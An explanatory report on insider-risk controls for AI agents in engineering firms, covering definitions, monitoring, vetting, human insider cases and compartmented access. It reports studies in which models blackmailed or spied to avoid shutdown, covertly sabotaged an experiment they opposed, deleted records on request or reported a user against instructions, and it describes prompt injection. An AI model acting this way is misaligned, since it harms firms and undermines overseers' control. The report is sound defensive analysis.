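# Insider-Risk Controls for AI Agents in Engineering Firms

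## Why are AI agents in engineering firms treated as insiders?

Engineering firms keep their software and their chip and machine designs in systems restricted to staff and contractors, and they now give AI agents access too. An AI agent is a system that runs on a language model and pursues a task by calling tools to read files, run commands or send requests, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. Security specialists call a person with access to such systems an insider, and many now apply the word to agents. In that wider sense, an insider is anyone or anything with authorized access to an organization's systems, information or premises. Insider risk is the chance that such access leads to harm through malice, error or takeover by an outsider.

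The practice of calling AI agents insiders spread quickly in 2026. *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reports that on October 10 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, published an essay urging companies to treat models as insider risks. Nine days later the company announced security controls for agents, and one of its vice presidents used the idea in a headline, *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026). Customers seem to agree. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey of 600 security chiefs that found insider risk from AI agents at 95% of companies, though the firm behind the survey, Trellix, sells security products.

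### One bug fix and the systems it touches

Suppose a customer complains that a pump controller freezes after a restart. An engineer asks a coding agent to fix the bug, run the tests and propose the change. The agent's work might go like this:

1. It opens the complaint in the issue tracker, along with the customer's log files and any comments from colleagues.
2. It searches the design repository, which is a versioned store of source code, chip or mechanical designs, specifications and their history. The search may lead through files that have nothing to do with pumps.
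3. It looks up the controller's specification and some old design notes in the firm's internal documents.
4. It sends what it has read to the model provider, the company that runs the language model, and gets back the next step to take. This happens again and again throughout the task.
5. It edits files and runs commands, either on the engineer's own laptop or on a rented machine.
6. It calls on the build system, meaning the tools that turn source into a product. These include package stores, automated pipelines and the signing keys that mark a release as genuine.
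7. It submits the change to the code-review tool and posts a note in the team's chat, and a colleague decides whether to accept the fix.

In total, the agent used eight systems to work on one bug. A human engineer would have used all of them except the model provider's, so the agent's access is normal for the job except that it involves one outside company, the provider.

Much of what an agent reads may be a trade secret, which is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. CISA, the US federal cybersecurity agency, includes engineering information, processes, programs and manufacturing codes among trade secrets on its page *Defining Insider Threats*. A single repository may hold nearly all of these.

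Most of the eight systems require a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves who is asking and what they may do. A firm can issue an agent its own credentials, but an agent on an engineer's laptop may also have ambient authority, meaning access that a program has merely because of where it runs. *AI Insider Threat* (McDaniel, 2026) points to keys left in settings files, logs and open command-line sessions, any of which can let an agent act as somebody else. McDaniel's employer, GitGuardian, sells tools for finding stray keys, but the point holds regardless. Agents that run on employees' machines are common enough that, as Riley reports, Microsoft's discovery tools recognize 60 types of them, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

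The standard remedy is least privilege, the rule that each user or program gets only the access its work requires. Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) presents it as the same approach the company takes to employee accounts, software and devices. For the pump bug, the agent might be allowed to read one repository and write to one branch of it, with no access to signing keys. But nobody knows at the outset which files the bug will lead to, so firms are tempted to grant too much access.

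Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which they wrongly treat text in material they read as an instruction. Ordinary programs mostly lack this weakness. An outsider wrote the pump complaint, and other outsiders wrote the documentation of any public package that the build system downloads. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written jointly by six security agencies from five countries, warns that even a web search can bring such text into an agent's working material. The agencies advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which rules out using one on a firm's main design repository.

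### Do the official definitions cover software?

Whether an AI agent counts as an insider depends on whether the definition requires an insider to be human, and whether it requires misuse as well as access. The best-known American definitions differ on these points. They come from CISA, the standards institute NIST, and the CERT Division at Carnegie Mellon University. NIST's glossary entry for *insider* lists more than one wording, and *Insider Threat or Insider Risk* (2020) gives the CERT Division's definition.

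| Definition | Who can be an insider | What it takes | Does an agent fixing a bug qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | "any person" | Present or past authorized access or knowledge | No |
| Carnegie Mellon University (CERT) | "an individual" | Present or past authorized access, with the potential to act harmfully | Probably not |
| NIST, from its catalog of security controls | "any person" | Authorized access | No |
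| NIST, from an Internet security glossary | "an entity" | Authorized access, used in a way that those who granted it did not approve | Only once it oversteps |

Read literally, none of the definitions of "insider" covers an agent that is doing its job properly. The definitions that require only access apply only to people, while those that include any entity require it to have already misused its access.

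McDaniel argues that all three bodies define insiders by access rather than intent, so an agent with trusted access qualifies under their definitions. The premise is correct, since NIST's definition of *insider threat* covers access used "wittingly or unwittingly" and CERT's also includes unintentional harm. But the definitions still require an insider to be a person, so the lack of an intent requirement is not enough to make an agent qualify.

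Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer explicitly widen the usual definition of an insider to include AI. In *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* (2025), a commentary for the British defense think tank RUSI, they define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, then propose replacing "person" with "entity." They had made the same substitution in a longer paper, *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025). The change is reasonable because an AI agent can now have the kind of access that made the original definition useful.

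CISA has so far not made that amendment. It revised its Insider Threat Mitigation Guide on September 9, 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that the new material on AI covers the use of AI to manipulate or deceive. Several practitioners thought this too narrow. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), Rex Booth, security chief at the identity company SailPoint, counts machine accounts and AI agents as insiders alongside contractors and vendors. CISA's own usage is not quite consistent, because it and five other agencies warn in their guidance on agents that an attacker can exploit a compromised agent "as an insider threat."

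### Four ways an agent's access can lead to harm

Practitioners commonly classify human insiders as malicious, negligent or compromised. Morey Haber, an adviser at the security company BeyondTrust, uses these categories in SecureWorld's article. Each has a rough counterpart among AI agents, and there is one more category specific to agents.

An agent that pursues a goal its operator did not intend is the counterpart of a malicious insider, even if it has no ill will. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximize a system's uptime, which might disable security updates because they require a restart.

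Much of the talk of models as "insider threats" goes back to Anthropic's 2025 study "Agentic Misalignment," which tested models in jobs at fictional companies. Some of them resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage when their goals or their continued operation were at stake. Anthropic cautioned that the tests deliberately limited the models' choices (Fortune, 2025), but the phrase still spread. Within two months, the law firm DLA Piper was briefing clients on what happens "when AI becomes the insider threat" (*Agentic misalignment*, 2025).

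Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) followed up with newer models in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They note that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but they also found new failures. In one simulation, an agent worked in an AI laboratory on a project whose next experiment it had opposed in earlier messages. The researchers ran the simulation 20 times with each of 12 models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs, 11 of them secretly. One other model took a single covert step. The remaining ten took no covert steps in 200 runs, although most of them sometimes blocked or altered the work without permission and told the team they had done so.

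These figures show that an agent can commit covert sabotage. They are weak evidence of how often this happens in real firms, because the researchers looked for scenarios that would produce it, and Gemini's output mentioned that the scenario might be a test in 12 of its 20 runs.

An agent can make a mistake, such as misreading a request, deleting the wrong folder or sending a file to the wrong place. Haber calls the human version negligence, but CISA separates negligent insiders, who know the rules and ignore them, from people who make accidental errors. An agent's mistakes usually look more like accidents. They may well be the most common problem with agents. According to WorkOS's *AI agents are an insider-risk problem, not a perimeter-security one* (2026), Google DeepMind reviewed about a million coding-agent runs and traced most flagged events to misinterpretation or overeagerness. Overeagerness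 falls somewhere between a mistake and an unintended goal. For example, an agent that rewrites a neighboring module to be helpful has understood the task but gone beyond it.

An agent steered by an outsider is like a compromised employee. The outsider may plant text for the agent to read (prompt injection) or steal the agent's credential and act in its name. Either way, the activity runs under a trusted identity, and the agencies warn that the logs can look legitimate and delay discovery.

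When an employee misuses an agent, the employee is the malicious insider under every official definition, and the agent is the tool. The agencies describe an employee who asks a software-updating agent to install a patch and also clear some security logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it, even though the employee's do not. Security engineers call an agent in this position a confused deputy. In an engineering firm, a departing designer could have an agent gather drawings from projects the designer never had permission to open.

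Lynch and colleagues tested something close to this with a fictional company founder who had paid himself $35,000 and wanted to hide the payment from investors. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sent the misleading notices and deleted the record of the payment on request, refusing only when the founder asked for altered board minutes. In another run of the same scenario, it passed facts from the founder's files to a lawyer and later warned the investors, after the founder had told it to stop. A firm might welcome that outcome in a case of fraud, but the agent would still have sent internal information outside the firm on its own initiative.

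Sources use "insider threat" inconsistently for AI agents. The six agencies use it for an agent that an attacker has compromised. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses "agentic insider threat" for a misaligned agent with no outside attacker, and claims that no evaluation before deployment can detect this threat. That is true only because the survey defines the threat as an agent that behaves well under evaluation, which excludes any agent that a test catches. Lynch and colleagues did catch some covert sabotage in simulation, so testing is worth doing, even if it cannot permanently rule out the threat.

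### Is "insider" the wrong word?

Some critics think the comparison is a mistake because an agent is software that acts within limits somebody configured. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, objects to language that credits AI with independent action, because it lets companies blame the agent when they failed to restrict it. Higgins is writing about the word "rogue," but the objection applies equally to "insider." Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, argues more mildly that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. Even the six agencies, despite their warnings, call AI systems "fundamentally IT systems" and want firms to manage them within existing cybersecurity frameworks.

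Defenders of the insider label reply that configuration determines less of an agent's behavior than critics suppose. Martin and Mercer argue that nobody can explain an AI system's behavior directly from its code, any more than one can explain a person's behavior that way. Mrityunjay Gautam, security chief at the grocery-delivery company Instacart, makes a related point in Rasmussen (2026), *AI agents are the new insider threat*. He says security teams vet software by listing its components, which does not capture what an agent is. Gautam wants firms to treat agents as "thinking entities," but the argument requires only that permissions fix what an agent can do, while its choice among those actions depends on the model and on whatever it has just read.

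The defenders of the word "insider" have the stronger argument here. In the laboratory simulation, Gemini covertly made changes that went against the project lead's final decision. "It did what its configuration allowed" accurately describes those runs, but it would not have helped anyone predict them. Calling an agent an insider also doesn't excuse the company, which is responsible for what the agent's credentials can access, just as it is responsible for which doors a contractor's badge opens. Higgins's worry about blame is a good reason to record who granted the access.

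The critics have a stronger argument about motive. Programs for human insiders look for debt, resentment or an approaching resignation, and as WorkOS points out, an agent has none of these. WorkOS, Microsoft and Okta, which published Gautam's remarks, all sell identity software, so they gain when customers see agents as a new class of insider to manage. But both sides give much the same practical advice. Higgins blames missing restrictions, while Nadella argues that the most trustworthy system will be "the one that enables us to trust the model the least" and wants safeguards outside the model.

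## Which parts of an insider-threat program carry over to AI agents?

A firm that accepts the comparison with insiders can start from the programs many large employers already run to manage human insiders. The best-known public manual is the *Common Sense Guide* (2021) by Gardner, Horneman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's CERT Division. Its 22 practices draw on more than 3,000 insider cases collected over two decades. The collection includes only cases in which a court convicted the insider or found them liable, so it omits people who were never caught and probably contains few honest mistakes. US government agencies follow their own minimum standards from 2012, which require them, among other things, to monitor what users do on every classified network.

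Insider-threat programs aim to reduce the risk to critical assets "to acceptable levels," according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022), a set of training slides. They don't try to prevent every incident, and Gardner and colleagues tell firms that there will never be enough money for that. Reducing risk to an acceptable level is a sensible goal for AI agents too.

A mature program at the pump company would handle an engineer roughly like this. The firm checks the candidate's history before the first day. The new engineer signs a confidentiality agreement, takes security training and gets access to the repositories the job requires. Managers review that access from time to time. Software records the engineer's activity and compares it with a baseline of normal behavior. Colleagues know whom to tell if something worries them. Some steps, such as entering a machine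 room or using a signing key, take two people. If an alarm goes off, staff from security, personnel and legal investigate together. When the engineer leaves, the firm follows a checklist to close accounts and recover equipment.

### Vetting starts again with each model version

For AI agents, testing takes the place of a background check. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, urge the US government to extend its insider measures to AI models. Most of them work at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior. They note that officials judge everyone who seeks classified access against common guidelines and then keep vetting them under a program called Trusted Workforce 2.0. For a model, they propose adversarial testing in the setting where it will work, with the access it will have, to see whether it can misuse that access and whether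 it tends to.

Testing has a big advantage over a background check because it can be repeated. Nobody can put a job candidate through the same temptation 20 times and count the lapses, as Lynch and colleagues did with their models. But a background check looks at how someone behaved when no employer was watching, and a new model has no such past. It can only be tested, and models sometimes recognize tests. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* compares a misaligned agent to an employee who has absorbed a subtly wrong version of the organization's goals but looks loyal, does good work and passes security audits. The comparison is fair, and vetting has never solved this problem for people either.

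An engineer changes little in six months, but an agent may change more, because the model provider can replace the model and the firm can add a tool or rewrite the standing instructions. Test results apply to one combination of model, tools and instructions, so they should lapse when any of the three changes. The firm would keep using the old version until the new one had passed the same tests. Pistillo and colleagues similarly call for reliability to be "a continuously validated operational condition" and not something a buyer settles once. Repeated testing would be demanding for a company such as a pump manufacturer, and most engineering firms will rely on the provider's own tests, which do not include the firm's repositories.

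Agents that are copies of one model also share its flaws. Suppose one in a thousand engineers who pass vetting is a bad insider. A firm that hires 1,000 engineers can expect to have about one. If the same odds apply to a model, a firm that runs 1,000 agents on it has a 99.9% chance that none of them has the flaw and a 0.1% chance that all of them do. The average number of bad insiders is the same, but insider-threat programs for people are not designed for a whole department going bad at once.

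Real agents vary more than this because they work from different instructions and material, and even a flawed model misbehaves only some of the time. Still, almost all the covert interference in Lynch and colleagues' laboratory simulation came from one model.

Spreading the work over several providers reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. Anthropic's 2025 study of blackmail and espionage by models found similar behavior in models from different companies. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Anthropic took this as a sign of a more fundamental risk from models that act as agents. Anthropic also wrote that it knew of no cases of this behavior in real use at the time.

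### Reviewing and removing access

Access reviews carry over well. People collect permissions as they move between projects, and managers hesitate to revoke them because the person might need them again or take offense. An agent won't take offense, and a firm can review its access far more often than a person's and set it to expire when a task ends.

Removing access altogether is easier still. Shutting out an employee involves notice periods, a returned laptop and perhaps legal advice, and the former employee still remembers the designs. With an agent, a firm can revoke the credentials within minutes and delete its stored memory, though it cannot retrieve what the agent has already sent to the model provider. The usual mistake would be to overlook any keys, scheduled jobs or other agents that the agent may have created, all of which can outlast it. Agents therefore need a termination checklist,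 like the one for people in CERT's guide.

Shutting off one bad agent may not solve the problem the way dismissing one bad employee normally does. If the fault lies in the model, every other agent running on that model has it too. If the agent followed an instruction planted in a file, the others may behave well until they open that file. Investigators therefore have to find the cause before the firm can know how many agents to stop. Pistillo and colleagues want organizations to write rules beforehand, including which behaviors disqualify a model and how staff contain it, and to hold a formal review after each removal.

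Investigators have better evidence about an agent than about a person, as long as the firm has saved it. They can read every file request and every command in order. They can also rerun the session with the same inputs to see whether the behavior recurs, which nobody can do with a person. Rerunning it requires a record of the exact model version, its instructions and everything it read, and the provider may since have retired that version. Investigators can ask the agent why it did something, but the answer is only more output from the model and deserves less weight than the log.

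### Monitoring and the problem of rare events

Monitoring is central to most insider-threat programs, and agents are in one way easier to monitor than people. An engineer can read a drawing on a screen, remember it and describe it later in conversation, while an agent can act only through tool calls, which the firm can record. But normal behavior is harder to define for an agent. CERT's guide recommends a baseline of normal behavior for networks and for workers. An engineer's baseline includes their usual hours, locations and projects. An agent works at any hour and may search half the company's code for one bug, and its behavior can change suddenly when the provider updates the model.

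Rarity is the larger problem. Suppose a firm runs 10,000 agent sessions a day, and one of them is misuse. Its monitoring software catches 95% of misuse and wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions. On an average day:

- True alarms: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95
- False alarms: 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100

Staff therefore face about 100 false alarms for each true one. If each alarm takes 15 minutes to check, checking them all takes about 25 hours of work a day, more than three people can do in normal shifts. The software would also miss about 18 cases of misuse a year.

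A better detection rate barely changes this. Software that caught every case would still produce 100 false alarms for each true one. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000 before true and false alarms were equally common. If each flagged session went through a second check with the same error rates as the first, and the two checks made their errors independently, about one false alarm and 0.9 true ones would remain each day. But if both checks use the same language model, they will tend to misclassify the same sessions, and the second will remove far fewer of the false alarms.

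The same arithmetic applies to programs for people, where false alarms do more harm. A false alarm about an engineer may lead to an awkward interview and resentment, whereas one about an agent pauses a session, which someone can approve or run again with narrower access. A firm could probably tolerate pausing 1% of its agent sessions, so it can make its alarms much more sensitive for agents than for staff. However, a reviewer who has approved 99 paused sessions in a row may approve the next one without reading it.

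Some of those false alarms are also useful, because the calculation counts everything except misuse as harmless. A firm would want to know about many of the misreadings and overeager actions that made up most of what Google DeepMind's review found. For insiders in general, *The Unwitting Accomplice Behind the Modern Insider Threat*, from ISACA, the professional body for IT auditors, attributes most incidents to a mixture of access, convenience and weak oversight, and only a minority to espionage and malice. Monitoring for harmful actions, whatever their cause, suits agents better than monitoring for bad intent.

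### Colleagues and second approvers

Insider-threat programs for people depend heavily on coworkers, who notice things that software does not. Engineers can do the same for agents if they know where to report odd behavior and don't just close the session and start another. Many will close it, because a strange result feels like a glitch and reporting a glitch feels like a waste of time. A firm could make reporting easier with a button that saves the session and sends it to the security team.

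Agents can also watch other agents. Pistillo and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring that reports and promptly blocks a model's attempts at misaligned actions, and at 10,000 sessions a day much of that work has to be automatic. But relying on an agent to report the people it works for would be unwise, because in Lynch and colleagues' test with the fictional founder, the same model covered for its user in one run and reported him in another. Such unpredictable reporting is of little use to a security team, which needs to know what it will hear about.

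The two-person rule, which stops one insider from doing serious damage alone, carries over to AI agents if the second party is independent. Suppose an approver misses one bad request in 100. Two approvers who err independently will both miss only one in 10,000. If they are two copies of one model reading the same text, they may well miss the same requests, which would keep the rate close to one in 100. A firm gets the full benefit only when the second approver is a person with time to review the request, or at least a different model that has seen different material. Code review is already a two-person rule, and coding agents strain it by producing changes faster than people can read them.

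### Deterrence and warning signs

Insider programs also try to influence what people want to do. Employees sign agreements and take training partly so that they know what they could lose by breaking the rules. An agent has no salary, reputation or liberty to lose. A firm can write a threat into the agent's instructions, but it has no penalty to impose, so the threat might change the agent's behavior only in the way any other text might.

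Personal warning signs are also missing in AI agents. Istari's *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats*, a summary of the CERT research, lists termination and resignation as the two most common sources of stress before an incident. A manager can see these coming and respond. CERT's guide also recommends positive incentives and reports that insiders misbehave less where they feel that their organization supports them. Pistillo and colleagues want to adapt measures used for people, including engaging with insiders who seem to be moving toward a harmful act. Their minimum measures for AI models are testing, monitoring and control, with no equivalent of that engagement. They call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. That may be true of the damage, but the means of preventing it differ.

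In *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Francesca Gomez drew on two theories about people. The "critical pathway" model traces how stress pushes a susceptible employee toward a harmful act, and situational crime prevention tries to change the circumstances that make a crime tempting. Gomez tested various safeguards in Anthropic's blackmail scenario, in which an agent with access to company email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is also having an affair. The tests covered ten models and 66,600 samples.

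With no safeguard, the models resorted to blackmail in an average of 38.73% of samples. The most effective single change was to give the agent a channel for raising its concern with somebody outside the dispute, with a guaranteed pause and an independent review. This reduced the blackmail rate to 1.21%, and when Gomez also added a compliance bulletin to the agent's email, the rate fell to 0.85%. An agent has no private life, but its situation can contain something like a stressor, and a firm can give it a harmless way to respond. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, also used the affair as leverage when nobody was threatening to replace them or change their goals, so a program that watched only for stressful situations would have missed those cases.

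The drop is large, but the experiment tested one kind of blackmail in one fictional company, and the channel might affect design theft differently. The 38.73% figure also comes from 2025 models, which predate the progress Anthropic has since reported. The channel's guaranteed pause would let an agent delay its own shutdown by raising a concern, so a firm would need to set a time limit and keep the power to stop an agent immediately in an emergency.

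Lynch and colleagues' newer simulation also suggests that a chance to object is not enough. In the AI laboratory, Gemini nearly always interfered even though it had already voiced its objections. The laboratory had no independent reviewer of the kind Gomez provided, and it would be worth testing whether a model accepts an independent review that goes against it. Until someone shows that it does, firms can cheaply add an escalation channel to their access limits, but it would be a poor replacement for them.

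### How well have these programs worked on engineers?

A measure is worth carrying over to agents only if it works on people. Three well-documented American cases from engineering settings, or involving the administrators who run such systems, are not encouraging.

The CIA lost its hacking tools from a software development network, and in March 2017 WikiLeaks began to publish material from the agency's Center for Cyber Intelligence. That October, a CIA task force concluded that an employee had stolen the data in the spring of 2016. A redacted excerpt of its report came out in court filings, and Senator Wyden (2020) attached it to a letter to the Director of National Intelligence. Because the network had no user activity monitoring and no robust server audits, the task force could only estimate that the employee took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes.

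The agency monitored its main office systems, but the development network was a "mission system," which engineers ran outside the central IT department's control for speed. Users shared administrator passwords and had indefinite access to historical data. Most of the sensitive tools were not in compartments, which are open only to people admitted by name or role. The network still had its security certification and met every agency requirement of the time.

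Nobody at the CIA noticed the theft for about a year, until WikiLeaks announced it. If a foreign state had taken the data and kept quiet, the task force wrote, "we might still be unaware of the loss." The insider-threat program also had gaps. Medical staff, personnel, security and line managers sometimes failed to combine what they knew, and the program's reviews of privileged users left out those on mission systems. The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the folder of finished tools, partly because that folder had stronger protection. It recommended strict need-to-know access for such tools and more segmentation of knowledge, tools and people.

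The National Security Agency (NSA) tried to repair its controls in a hurry after a contractor, Edward Snowden, took about 1.5 million documents between August 2012 and May 2013. It started 40 "Secure-the-Net" initiatives and told Congress in June 2015 that 34 were complete. Congress then asked for an audit. The resulting report, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), covers seven initiatives that the auditors considered higher risk. The government later declassified the report with heavy redactions.

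| Initiative | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| A new model for system administration, with tiers of access | Done |
| A count of administrators, and removal of privileges they did not need | Done |
| Two-person access to data centers and machine rooms | Partly done, with unlocked server racks at three of the four sites visited |
| Two-stage login for administrators | Partly done, with some high-risk users left out |
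| Technology to monitor privileged users | Not fully in place |
| Fewer privileged users | No reduction |
| Fewer people allowed to move data on removable media | No reduction |

The NSA's attempts to reduce access are the most instructive part. Before the breach, the agency did not know how many privileged users it had. It later revoked one group's privileges and made its members apply to get them back, which gave it a starting figure. According to the Office of Inspector General, the agency then reported that figure as a reduction, while the actual number rose steadily. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017), a trade-press account of the audit, reports that the NSA cut its system administrators, which is true of the initial removals but leaves out the later growth in privileged users overall. The agency called its progress "a good news story" and said that no one could eliminate insider risk entirely.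 The auditors agreed that the risk could not be eliminated but did not change their findings.

Linwei Ding was a software engineer who worked on Google's AI data centers. The Department of Justice's indictment describes Google's confidentiality terms, code of conduct and security training. Google also had logs, but nobody acted on what they contained. According to the department's account of the charges, Ding began copying trade secrets to a personal account on May 21, 2022, and continued until May 2, 2023, by which time the account held more than 500 files. During that period, he was also in talks with one Chinese technology company and setting up another, both without Google's knowledge.

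Ding resigned on December 26, 2023. Three days later, Google learned that he had presented himself at a Beijing investor conference as the chief executive of a Chinese company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024). Google only then suspended his access, searched his past network activity and found the uploads, more than 19 months after the first one. Reporting by colleagues had also failed. Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* quotes the indictment's account of another employee who had helped hide Ding's absences from the office at his request.

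A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. He stole more than two thousand pages, including details of Google's custom AI chips and of the software that links thousands of them, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August the judge dismissed the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government, or knew that he would, but upheld the theft counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports.

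The three famous failures show where insider programs were weak, but not how often such programs succeed, because prevented thefts rarely reach court and deterred ones leave no trace. The CIA and Google both learned of their losses from events outside their own monitoring, even though Google's records contained the evidence. The CIA's formal program did not cover the network where its engineers worked, and coding agents are now most useful on that kind of network. A firm that extends its program to agents should first check that the program covers its development systems. The NSA's list of people was unreliable, so the firm should also keep a more reliable list of its agents and their privileges.

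### Employees who work through an agent

Everything in the insider-threat program for humans still applies to an employee who instructs an agent, including deterrence, since a court can punish an engineer who uses an agent to steal. But the agent makes the engineer's behavior harder to interpret.

File volume is the clearest example of a warning sign that carries over poorly. Ding's 500 files, spread over almost a year, might have stood out in a good monitoring system. But a coding agent might open 500 files to trace one difficult bug, so a large number of file reads means little. Comparing what the agent opened with what the employee asked it to do is more useful. An agent asked to fix a pump controller, for example, has no obvious reason to read the turbine drawings. This works only if the logs record the agent's actions separately from the user's and link the two.

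Requests to AI agents give investigators a new kind of evidence. A file log shows that somebody opened a drawing but not why. People who work through an agent have to say what they want, and the firm can keep a record of it. Such records would have been valuable in many older investigations, although a careful thief can give an agent an innocent reason, just as they could give one to a colleague. The records also hold a great deal of what employees think and worry about, including half-formed ideas and complaints about the boss. Gardner and colleagues discuss privacy law and civil liberties for ordinary monitoring, and the case for restraint is stronger for these records. Firms should tell staff what they keep and limit who can read it, preferably to investigators with a specific reason.

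The test with the fictional founder showed that a firm should not count on the agent to refuse. The firm has to rely on access limits instead, and these matter most when somebody is about to leave. An engineer who hands in notice may lose access to sensitive projects that same day, but this achieves little if the engineer's agent keeps its own broader permissions. Scheduled agents are easy to overlook because nobody is using them at the time. An agent that an engineer set up to summarize design changes every Friday will keep sending summaries to the same address after the engineer has left, unless the departure checklist includes it.

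## Does need-to-know still work when an agent does the reading?

An agent that emails a summary of design changes every Friday can leak designs even if nobody leaves the firm, because the summary may draw on projects that some recipients aren't allowed to see. Governments and defense contractors have long relied on need-to-know to prevent this. Under this rule, even people with clearance see information only if their current work requires it. Organizations divide their secrets into labeled compartments and admit people to each one separately. Many engineering firms do something similar with project folders and access lists.

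Limits on how much people read and remember have always helped need-to-know work. An engineer with access to 40 projects might open three of them in a week and forget most of what was in them. People can therefore hold far more access than they use without much harm. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite one vendor's analysis of cloud systems in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. An agent with the same access may search everything it can open, combine what it finds and include it in whatever it writes next, so much more information can spread.

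### The rules behind compartments

In a compartmented system, every file and every user has a label. A military label consists of a level, such as Secret or Top Secret, and a set of compartments. One label covers another if its level is at least as high and its set includes all of the other's compartments. Someone with Top Secret clearance for compartment A can read a Secret file in A but not a Secret file in B.

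Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, began to put such systems on a mathematical footing. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, reduces their model to two rules:

- Reading: a program may read a file only if the program's label covers the file's label.
- Writing: a program may write to a file only if the file's label covers the program's label.

In short, the rules are "no reading up, no writing down." The writing rule lets a program with no clearance write to a Secret file that it cannot read, which seems odd. Some systems allow writing only when the program and the file have the same label, so that such a program cannot damage the file.

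The writing rule is meant to stop leaks through copying. In Sandhu's example, Tom lets Dick, but not Harry, read a private file. Dick opens it in a text editor that Harry supplied, and the editor secretly copies it for Harry. The leak happens even though Tom's access list was correct and Dick did nothing wrong. Under the writing rule, a program that can read Secret files cannot create a file that an uncleared person can open, so the editor could not make a copy for Harry to read.

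Sandhu applies the writing rule to programs but not to people. A person with Secret clearance may write an unclassified memo, because the organization trusts them to leave the secrets out. Programs are not trusted in this way because they may contain hidden instructions. The rule should also apply to agents, since an agent can pick up hidden instructions from any file it reads, which is known as prompt injection. Firms would like to exempt agents, as Sandhu exempts people, so that an agent could read confidential specifications and then write a harmless note to a supplier. But it is also very hard to tell which files shaped a particular sentence in an agent's output. Sandhu assumes the worst case, that anything a program has read may be in anything it writes.

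### One question across three compartments

A chip firm designs chips around its own processor core. Customers add their own circuits, and a foundry manufactures the chips. The firm has three compartments. Core holds the processor's source code, Customer holds one customer's design, and Foundry holds the foundry's process data, such as how fast its transistors switch at each voltage. The customer and the foundry shared their data under confidentiality agreements.

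The customer's chip runs too slowly in a test, and an engineer asks an agent why. The agent reads the processor's source code, the customer's layout and the foundry's switching data. It finds that one signal path in the core is too long for the customer's wiring at low voltage. The explanation draws on all three compartments, so it is labelled Core, Customer and Foundry, and a reader needs clearance for all three. If the engineer has clearance for only Core and Customer, the agent must withhold the answer, even if it contains no foundry figures. The firm would do better to keep the agent out of the foundry data from the start, because the agent could then give a partial answer that the engineer may read.

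Even for an engineer with all three clearances, the labels cause trouble. Three compartments can form eight different labels, counting the empty one. If the agent's session starts with no label and gains one with each file, its choices shrink quickly:

| What the agent has just read | The session's label | Labels it may still write to |
|---|---|---|
| A public coding guide | None | 8 of 8 |
| The processor's source code | Core | 4 of 8 |
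| The customer's layout | Core, Customer | 2 of 8 |
| The foundry's switching data | Core, Customer, Foundry | 1 of 8 |

With n compartments, a session that has read from k of them can write to 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ of the 2ⁿ possible labels, so each new compartment it reads from halves the number. By the last row, the agent has identified the fix for the slow chip but isn't allowed to make it, because the fix belongs in the processor's source code, which has only the Core label. It can't post in the team's chat either, unless everybody there has all three clearances.

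Real systems give an agent even fewer labels to write at, because they use only a few of the possible combinations. Sandhu describes one based on military practice, with four levels and eight compartments. These allow 1,024 labels, but the system uses only 21. Apart from the top label, none combines more than three compartments, so an agent that has read from four can write only at the top. In the most sensitive systems, sometimes nobody is cleared for the top label, so nobody would be allowed to read the agent's answers.

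The model provider is also a reader, so the same rules require it to have clearance for all three compartments. The customer and the foundry may never have agreed to give it that clearance.

### Rival customers

Suppose the chip firm works for two competing carmakers. Fixed labels handle this badly, because what an engineer may open depends on what that engineer has already seen. Brewer and Nash formalized a rule for this in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), drawing on finance, where analysts must not advise a company while they know a competitor's secrets. The rule groups competing companies into conflict classes. An analyst may start with any company in a class, but after that may not see information about its competitors. An engineer who has opened one carmaker's design could still work for a phone maker, but not for the other carmaker.

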